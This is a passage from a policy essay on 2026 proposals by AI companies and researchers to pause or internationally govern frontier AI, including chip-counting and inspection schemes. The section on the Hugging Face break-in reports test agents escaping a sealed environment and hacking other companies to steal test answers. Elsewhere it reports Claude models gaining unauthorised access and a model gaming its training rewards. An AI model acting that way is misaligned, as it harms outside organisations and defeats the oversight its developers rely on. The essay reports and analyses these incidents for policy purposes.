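### "When AI builds itself"

Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, set out the conditions on which the company might still pause. The paper is mostly about how much of its own research Anthropic had handed to its AI model, Claude. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. Its best model made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and a newer one made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

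People at Anthropic still chose which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark did not think recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but they warned that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up.

Favaro and Clark argued that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. They said Anthropic could stop at once, but that would only change which company was in front, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime. Several news reports nonetheless made Anthropic's position sound like a demand to stop. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* described Anthropic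 as welcoming a unilateral slowdown.

For a pause to be meaningful, they thought, several things had to be in place:

- several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions
- each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped
- the agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates

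The Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that produced the paper, wrote that if systems for verifying a pause existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was a forecast rather than a promise, and Anthropic had just withdrawn a firmer commitment. Still, it was more useful than Hassabis's answer at Davos about a pause that everyone joined, because Anthropic named its conditions and took on some of the work of meeting them. The institute would research verification and bring policymakers and rival companies together to discuss coordination.

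Verification comes first because laboratories face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called a prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories are safer if both slow down than if both race, but each gains an advantage by racing, whatever the other does. With verification, the others can resume training as soon as they catch a cheat, who keeps only the head start gained before being caught. The IAEA similarly schedules its inspections according to how long a state would need to make a bomb. With AI, the time allowed for detection may have to shrink, since a laboratory whose models speed up its research could gain a lot in a month.

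Favaro and Clark admitted that even detecting a breach would be much harder than with other technologies. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses equipment with many other uses. A company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that verification can work for a complex technology. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites without an international agency. The US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

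The treaty is a better precedent than the IAEA for what Anthropic had in mind, because both sides gave something up and both carried out inspections. But its only two parties were governments, whereas an AI pause would involve competing companies as well as the states that host them. Somebody would also have to decide whether a suspicious data centre amounted to a breach, and the paper called for an adjudicator without suggesting who it might be. Favaro and Clark also noted that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

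### The coalition in "Policy on the AI Exponential"

Six days after the paper appeared, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* revived the proposal for a coalition of democracies. For the United States, he wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold and the power to block unsafe ones.

Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety standards, so that companies did not face different ones in each country, and their regulators would learn from one another. They would also defend each other against hostile AI, cooperate on AI's economic effects and help spread its benefits, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have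 no inspectors of its own. Amodei wanted the advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily, and wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join."

Amodei's offer of chips is closer to the IAEA's original bargain than Altman's offer of access to American models, which came three weeks later. Chips, like reactor fuel then, are physical goods from a narrow supply chain, and a country cannot download a substitute. But Amodei, unlike the IAEA, set a political condition. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, including limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to accept those terms in return for chips, and Amodei seems to have expected some governments to refuse. If they did, the coalition would leave democracies better placed to "contain and outcompete"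 them.

This makes the essay hard to reconcile with the paper. Anthropic wanted laboratories in several countries to stop together, and China is the obvious second country, but Amodei wanted to deny Chinese laboratories the means to keep up. The two positions would be compatible if the chip controls succeeded, because Anthropic's pledge depended on developers "at or near the frontier", and a Chinese laboratory that fell far enough behind would no longer count. If the controls failed, Anthropic would need the cooperation of a government that the coalition had been trying to weaken.

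Anthropic's other work would not have reassured Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Amodei also kept warning about China's government during the summer. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Amodei stressed in July the danger that authoritarian states would build more powerful models than US ones.

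Amodei foresaw a time, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful AI would be less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He thought more aggressive regulation might then be necessary but did not describe it. He said governments should design policies for the dangers already emerging and prepare to respond faster to new ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked other companies. It had been testing the cybersecurity skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios reported that the agents had also hacked Modal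 Labs and possibly others.

The damage was small, and Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, thought the agents had been trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a long-term scheme. The timing is more troubling for anyone designing a verification system, because Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. An agreement that relied on companies to declare such incidents would have missed this one at first, even if OpenAI had been completely honest.

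Anthropic then checked its own records and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment at another organisation had given the models internet access. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

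### A request for brakes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of capabilities outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

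The Pacing the Frontier statement makes one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories were asking for the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Other signatories went further. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

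The number of signatures grew quickly. The statement had 1,134 on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison later gave 1,324. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In all, 267 people signed anonymously. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. He also noted that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

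Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg are not among the best-known names at the start of the list. However, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, Axios reported. Hassabis had already proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown.

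OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Anthropic cited its own June paper on self-improvement. OpenAI was a little more guarded, saying it believed that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that the statement was still "softpedaling". He thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine escaped software, when many signatories feared the end of humanity. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would be much use against self-improving machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be, so that people who disagreed about the danger could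 sign the same text.

He has a point, and the long list of names is impressive for an industry with so many rivalries. But signing a request this modest shows little about how many of the signatories, or their employers, would accept an actual limit. The statement also gives almost no detail about the international part. It names no countries and proposes no treaty, inspectors or deadline. Ball suggested the US and China would be enough to begin with. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

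### September: "we must slow the pace"

On 31 August Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Twelve days later its chief executive called for a slowdown unconditionally, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

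He had two reasons. AI was advancing much faster than before, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first asked for one, because they could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought there was now plenty to learn, and that an extra year or two of research before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside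 evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought progress would "still seem fast".

The plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so they could examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

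The first step would start to provide a way to know what happens inside a laboratory, which Anthropic's June paper had identified as missing. It is also more intrusive than testing a model shortly before release, and evaluators already inside might notice a secret training run. But it depends on the company letting them in. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. That could work in the US and allied countries, but it would not get evaluators into a laboratory in Beijing.

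The second step may be illegal, since antitrust law can bar competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had raised the antitrust issue when he signed the July statement.

China becomes involved at the third step, and Amodei thought the first stages of pacing could preserve America's lead. This resembles his January argument that democracies could use part of a lead to be cautious. It also means they could slow down without China only for a limited time, since each month of slowing down would shorten that lead.

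*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other AI leaders quickly supported him. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, which White wrote for a privacy professionals' association, reports more mixed reactions from policymakers. In its September posts, OpenAI asked for compatible rules on when to slow or stop, but left each government to decide whether to enforce them.

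### Stock market listings and training pauses

The appeals came while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June paper. When a company warns that its product is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it also promotes the product's power to investors. A joint slowdown might also help the leading companies by stopping weaker rivals from catching up.

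The timing is weak evidence of a motive, though. Preparing a listing takes months, so almost anything Anthropic published in mid-2026 would have come close to one. More than 250 employees of Google and Meta, which had been publicly traded for years, signed the July statement on its first day. Those who signed anonymously were not seeking publicity. A call to limit growth also seems unlikely to attract investors who are paying for growth, although it evidently did not deter them. Anthropic went public in November in the largest initial offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

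A company's actions are better evidence than statements that require no sacrifice. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, specifically reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error for a reward. Anthropic paused the riskier kinds of this training for several weeks, along with cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments (the practice tasks and the software around them) were still closed, awaiting review or better monitoring.

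Some of the decisions that slowed Anthropic's work came before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new features.

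The pauses set both companies back in a race where leads are counted in months. They also made engineering and commercial sense, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers may lose customers or face lawsuits. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both companies had slowed parts of their work "but neither is stopping". The pauses suggest that the safety concerns were sincere, but they are weak evidence of whether either company would accept an international limit when nothing had gone wrong.

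Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses "a good first step" in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the whole frontier rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The embedded evaluators are a better test of Anthropic's intentions, because their access is meant to continue between accidents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR now had access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports, so METR can publish conclusions that could worry Anthropic's new shareholders.

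## How specific the proposals were, measured against full designs

By mid-July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called their prescriptions "remarkably similar" because all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models and the US to set the terms. They agreed mostly on what to prevent. A government founding any of the bodies that executives have proposed since 2023 would have to answer at least eight questions, many of which the executives left open.

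The table below draws on the 2023 post by OpenAI's founders and the July 2026 framework by Hassabis. Hassabis has described his CERN idea only in interviews. In one at Davos, he imagined "all the best minds in the world" taking the final steps to AGI together (New Savanna, 2026). OpenAI's column for 2026 combines the June plan by Altman and Pachocki with SiliconANGLE's description of the forum Altman proposed in July. The last column gives Anthropic's conditions for a pause, published in June.

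| Question | OpenAI, 2023 | Hassabis's CERN | Hassabis, July 2026 | OpenAI, June–July 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce existential risk from superintelligence | Take the final steps to AGI jointly | Test frontier models for serious dangers | Set standards, assess risks, share access, slow development if needed | Give society and safety research time to catch up |
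| Members | Unstated | The world's best scientists; countries unstated | A US body covering any laboratory with a frontier model | Countries and companies that follow the rules, led by the US | Several leading laboratories in more than one country |
| Trigger | A threshold of capability or resources; level unstated | AGI drawing near; no test stated | Benchmark scores; levels unstated | Unstated | Required, but unstated |
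| Powers | Inspect, audit, restrict deployment, require security | Do research; any power over others unstated | Test models, later bar them from the US market, coordinate a slowdown | Set standards and control access; means of slowing development unstated | Laboratories agree to stop or slow down; adjudicator unstated |
| Verification | Track computing power and energy | Unstated | Test each model before release | Unstated | Required; method still to be researched |
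| Sanctions | Unstated | Unstated | No sales in the US, once the tests are compulsory | No access through the forum | Unstated |
| Funding | Unstated | Unstated | Mostly industry | Unstated | Unstated |
| Timetable | "Eventually", after voluntary and national steps | Before AGI | Running by the end of 2026; no date for compulsory tests | "Ultimately" | Unstated |

None of the executives gave a numerical threshold for which models their proposals would cover, so a company could not tell whether its next model would be included. Only Hassabis said who would pay. The two proposals that include a penalty both rely on withholding something American, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to US approval. The most detailed proposal is for a national body, and the least detailed is Hassabis's CERN, which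 would have changed the industry the most.

### Regulators that certify countries

The executives could have drawn on their own staff's work for details. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the survey published in July 2023, had several authors from Google DeepMind, and another was Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, whose founders had thanked him at the end of their May post. The survey divided the work among four bodies. A commission would build expert agreement on the risks, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a "collaborative" would spread access to advanced AI, and a safety project would do research.

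Keeping these jobs apart has a practical advantage, because a body that spreads a technology has a reason to be lenient with those who misuse it. The IAEA has faced that tension since 1957. Altman's 2026 forum would set standards, analyse risks and hand out access, which are three of the four jobs.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes one version of the governance organisation in detail. Its International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. Each country would write the international standards into its own law and regulate its own laboratories, and the organisation would check whether the country was doing this properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states in much the same way, leaving each state to license its own airlines.

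Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Altman's forum would punish customers, whereas certification would penalise the country failing to control its laboratories, giving its exporters a reason to complain to their own government.

The import ban has become less workable, however. When companies in every industry use AI to write software and design products, customs officers cannot tell which goods were made without it. The ban would become something like a general trade embargo, which few countries would impose on the US or China over a failed audit. The ban on selling chips is easier to apply because chips are easy to identify. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government's military projects would be exempt.

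### Treaties between the US and China

A more drastic design would stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for this purpose by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and explains each part. The US and China would lead it through an Executive Council that could later admit others. Scher and colleagues start with these two because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the US paused alone. They think someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years if both paused, so the treaty would also have to bind everyone else.

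The treaty would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was standard for AI training in 2023 and 2024. These are severe limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty's maximum.

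Member states would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on them might later replace some visits. A country that refused to join could face export controls and economic sanctions. If it kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to "other means" of disrupting the work, which presumably include sabotage or force.

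The restrictions could last for decades and would end only after certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

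Plan A, a scenario from July 2026, would let development continue under joint control. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will cut corners. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other see what they were doing, with no global regulator.

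Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an unusual sanction. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would accept a similar arrangement. If either country caught the other in a violation, it could disable the other's computing power, but it would lose its own as a result.

Forethought, a research group, thinks this could make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. While the deal held, both countries would keep accumulating chips without using them to race. If it collapsed, they could turn a huge stockpile to AI research at once. The added risk matters little to someone who already thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. But if the chance of catastrophe without a deal is around 10%, partly because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, the stockpile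 could raise it a lot.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A "contains only half of a deal". Plan A explains how the two governments would watch and threaten each other, but it has no real procedures for making decisions together. That is a serious gap, because the US and China could verify each other perfectly and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to train. Anthropic had at least listed an adjudicator among the things a pause would need. Even so, Plan A is detailed enough for a critic to identify what it lacks, unlike the CERN proposal in Hassabis's interviews.

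### Can inspectors count chips as they count plutonium?

Each treaty depends on inspectors establishing that a country uses its declared data centres as it says and has no undeclared ones. The IAEA has the same two tasks with nuclear material, but chips are in some ways easier to monitor. They come in whole units with serial numbers, while plutonium can stick to the pipes of a reprocessing plant and cause a discrepancy in the accounts. Few companies can make advanced chips. They are also expensive, at roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and frontier training needs thousands of them.

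Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a level that American lawmakers have used as a threshold. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice it manages perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost about $900 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A site of that size is hard to hide because its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from outside. An inspector could then go in and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. The cabling would also help show what the chips were used for, because chips that train one model together need much faster connections than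 chips that handle separate customers' requests.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Ordinary training keeps thousands of them working in step for weeks, while the load from customers rises and falls with the time of day. Electricity records can show the difference, but reinforcement learning blurs it because a model trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. A stronger check would require the company to save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick one of these copies at random, repeat the next stretch of training on chips they trusted, and see whether the result matched the next copy. A match would confirm that the declared work had produced the declared model, though the inspectors would need access to the company's code and data, or a machine they trusted to process both for them.

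A company can also use fewer chips and run them for longer. The same run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, the size of a cluster xAI had just begun using when *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, surveyed the industry in 2024. On 3,000 chips it would take more than two and a half years. Inspectors would therefore have to add up a site's computation over months or years, because a count on the day of a visit would reveal little about the total.

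#### More efficient training

The largest difference from plutonium is that the amount a cheat needs keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continues, a model equal to the one in the example would need these numbers of chips for a 100-day run:

| Years later | Operations | Chips for 100 days |
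|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

After three years the hidden site would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which is what a large office building might use. An inspector still looking for runs of 10²⁶ operations would overlook it, even if every declaration was honest and every chip had been counted. The computation needed can also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues report that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut it by a factor of about seven. The IAEA has never had to plan for a similar drop in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

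A lower threshold helps for a while. A training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 H100s for 100 days. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would take about five years to reach that limit, although they could pass 10²² operations in under three weeks. The limits on training and unmonitored chips work together reasonably well today, but the inspectorate would have to keep tightening them, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

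The proposal would restrict research that makes training more efficient. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had broken the rules.

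Restricting research follows from the proposal's premises, because a limit on chips alone would become less effective over time. But IAEA inspectors do not tell physicists what they may study. A treaty that sends officials to question researchers about their ideas comes close to the "global surveillance regime" that OpenAI's founders gave as a reason not to attempt a ban.

#### Copied models and private owners

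Nuclear accounting works because nobody can duplicate plutonium. If a thief takes some, the remaining stock no longer matches the records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and takes no chips. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it did. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues admit that this would require more invasive measures, so they want development to stop before such a model exists. An inspectorate set up later would have to guard files as well as data centres, and it could do little about weights that a company had already posted online.

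Private ownership also complicates inspection. A safeguards agreement binds a state, which can order its nuclear operators to keep records and admit inspectors. Most frontier chips belong to companies that rent them to customers, often in other countries. The owner of a data centre may not know what a customer is training, and a bank or hospital using the same building will not want foreign inspectors looking at its data. AI laboratories will also worry that an inspector who can verify a training run may learn enough to imitate it.

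Verification may still work despite these difficulties. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. According to Plan A, monitoring would add at most 1% to the cost of a new data centre, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That last claim is probably right for now, but each improvement in algorithms weakens it, and a secret project that stole the open projects' model weights would not need to keep up.

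The nuclear analogy is a fair guide to finding large data centres but a poor guide to almost everything that happens afterwards. It also suggests starting early, while the sites are still big enough to find and before many more chips are in circulation. The lack of dates in the executives' proposals is therefore a more serious problem than the lack of legal details.

### What a shared laboratory would do

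The best-known design for a single laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), in the same month that Hassabis told the Guardian about a CERN for AI safety. Member states would fund one highly secure laboratory to develop advanced AI and ban its development everywhere else in the world. They would leave narrow AI alone and share the benefits among themselves.

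Hassabis left open what would happen to the companies' own laboratories. MAGIC would require them to stop their frontier work, but the paper expressly leaves aside whether the ban is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. Enforcement would need the chip inspections described above, so a CERN of this kind would have to include an IAEA or come after one.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, made a far more practical plan with almost the opposite aim. Its researchers wanted Europe to catch up with the American companies. Their plan followed a proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to pool resources on CERN's example. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes EU and associated European countries, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada, as founding members. Other countries could join as partial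 members, without votes or access to the most sensitive work.

The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its annual cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay each year, and spending would have to continue because AI chips last only about four years. The EU and member governments would provide most of the initial money, and private partners would provide some. The laboratory could later earn more by licensing models and renting out spare chips.

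Petropoulos and colleagues also specified who would be in charge. Political representatives would decide strategy. Their votes would be weighted partly by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority. An executive director would run the laboratory from day to day. Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians, one on whether the work served the laboratory's mission and the other on whether to scale up or release its models. A member that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the mission could lose its vote, its access or its membership.

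Five researchers at a think tank produced a budget, a voting rule and a legal basis. They chose a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership that can accept public and private money, because a treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to negotiate. The EU's supercomputing partnership, which has this form, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The researchers' proposal suggests that institutional detail need not wait for diplomats, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could have paid for similar work.

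#### One laboratory or many

CERN succeeded partly because no rival was building a larger accelerator for profit, but a European AI laboratory would have many competitors. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips across the EU's public supercomputers in 2024, while Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The laboratory might well produce safer models, and European governments would depend less on American AI. But it would also add a competitor, whereas Hassabis spoke of scientists taking the final steps together.

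A laboratory with a monopoly would end the race but concentrate all the danger in one place. If competing companies make different mistakes, outsiders can compare their models, but with a sole laboratory they would have no other models to compare. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests some substitutes. One team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, separately from the people managing the risks. Another would prepare for crises such as theft of the model's weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. These precautions are sensible, though everyone involved would still answer to the same project.

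A smaller laboratory that studied only safety would avoid the monopoly, but Chatham House noted that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch risks develop. Anthropic has done the reverse by giving METR's staff access inside the company.

#### Publish or keep secret

CERN's Convention requires it to publish its results, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. The laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would become less open as its models advanced. It would open-source early models so that small firms could build on them. Once models became too risky to open-source, it would license the weights to vetted companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers, and customers could only send requests to them. Sensitive research would likewise move from networks of universities to closed teams in secure buildings.

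Some writers on Plan A want more openness, even at the frontier. Planned Obsolescence argues for complete transparency about research, so that people could "learn what's scary and stop doing that". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nobody can make sense of AI without open and reproducible science. Transparency would also help with verification, because rival governments that can read each other's research have less reason to suspect each other.

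Published research would include better training methods, which would let a hidden project manage with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict the same work that advocates of openness want published. The choice depends on whether the greater danger is a cheat who learns from published work or a government that races because it cannot see what its rival is doing. Openness looks like the smaller risk while training still takes tens of thousands of chips, but its risk grows as that number falls. Physicists at CERN never had to make this choice, and Hassabis did not say which side he would take.

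### The case for leaving the details to diplomats

The best argument for vague proposals is that the people who first propose an institution only need to state its aim. When President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, he left the procedures and the size of each country's contribution to later private talks. Governments took almost three years to agree on the agency's Statute, and a detailed American draft might have given them more to reject. AI executives have even less standing to write a treaty than Eisenhower did. If OpenAI had published a complete draft treaty in 2023, critics would have said, with some justification, that the company was writing its own rules.

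Details also go out of date. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations set in 2023 would not have covered DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with one twenty-fifth of that amount. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever may have been wise to say only that there should be a threshold and leave the number to an agency.

This argument justifies some of the blanks in the table better than others. Company executives cannot decide how many votes China should have or whether the UN should be involved, so they were right to leave those matters to governments. But Eisenhower proposed that the US and other governments hand over uranium from their own stocks, which gave negotiators something definite to discuss. An AI company could similarly have said how much it would pay towards an inspectorate, which buildings inspectors could enter, or what test result would make it stop training.

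The companies also know things that diplomats need, such as how their electricity use differs between training and serving customers, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and which records an inspector could check without learning their secrets. Governments can order companies to disclose some of this, but that takes time and legal powers, and the executives were warning that time was short. A company that published these figures would give negotiators a number to build on, like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, without writing its own rules.

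By 2026 outsiders had published thresholds, budgets and voting rules, and critics were already finding flaws in some of them. Hassabis had drawn up a fairly detailed plan for a national body, but no executive had drawn up an equally detailed plan for an international one.

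## What the companies lobbied for, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave officials a great deal of written advice on AI between 2022 and 2025, but an international agency was not among their main requests in any of the papers described below. They could have asked for one in a single sentence of a letter, without a finished design. OpenAI came closest in June 2026, when it suggested that policymakers begin to consider "international governance bodies".

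The companies' lobbying on national rules matters too, because OpenAI's founders had wanted individual countries to adopt safety requirements before governments created the agency. A company that resisted such requirements was also delaying the agency, unless it was seeking a better law. Letters and submissions are the most useful evidence of the companies' positions, because lobbyists in Washington list the bills they worked on in their quarterly reports but need not disclose which side they took.

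### The EU's AI Act

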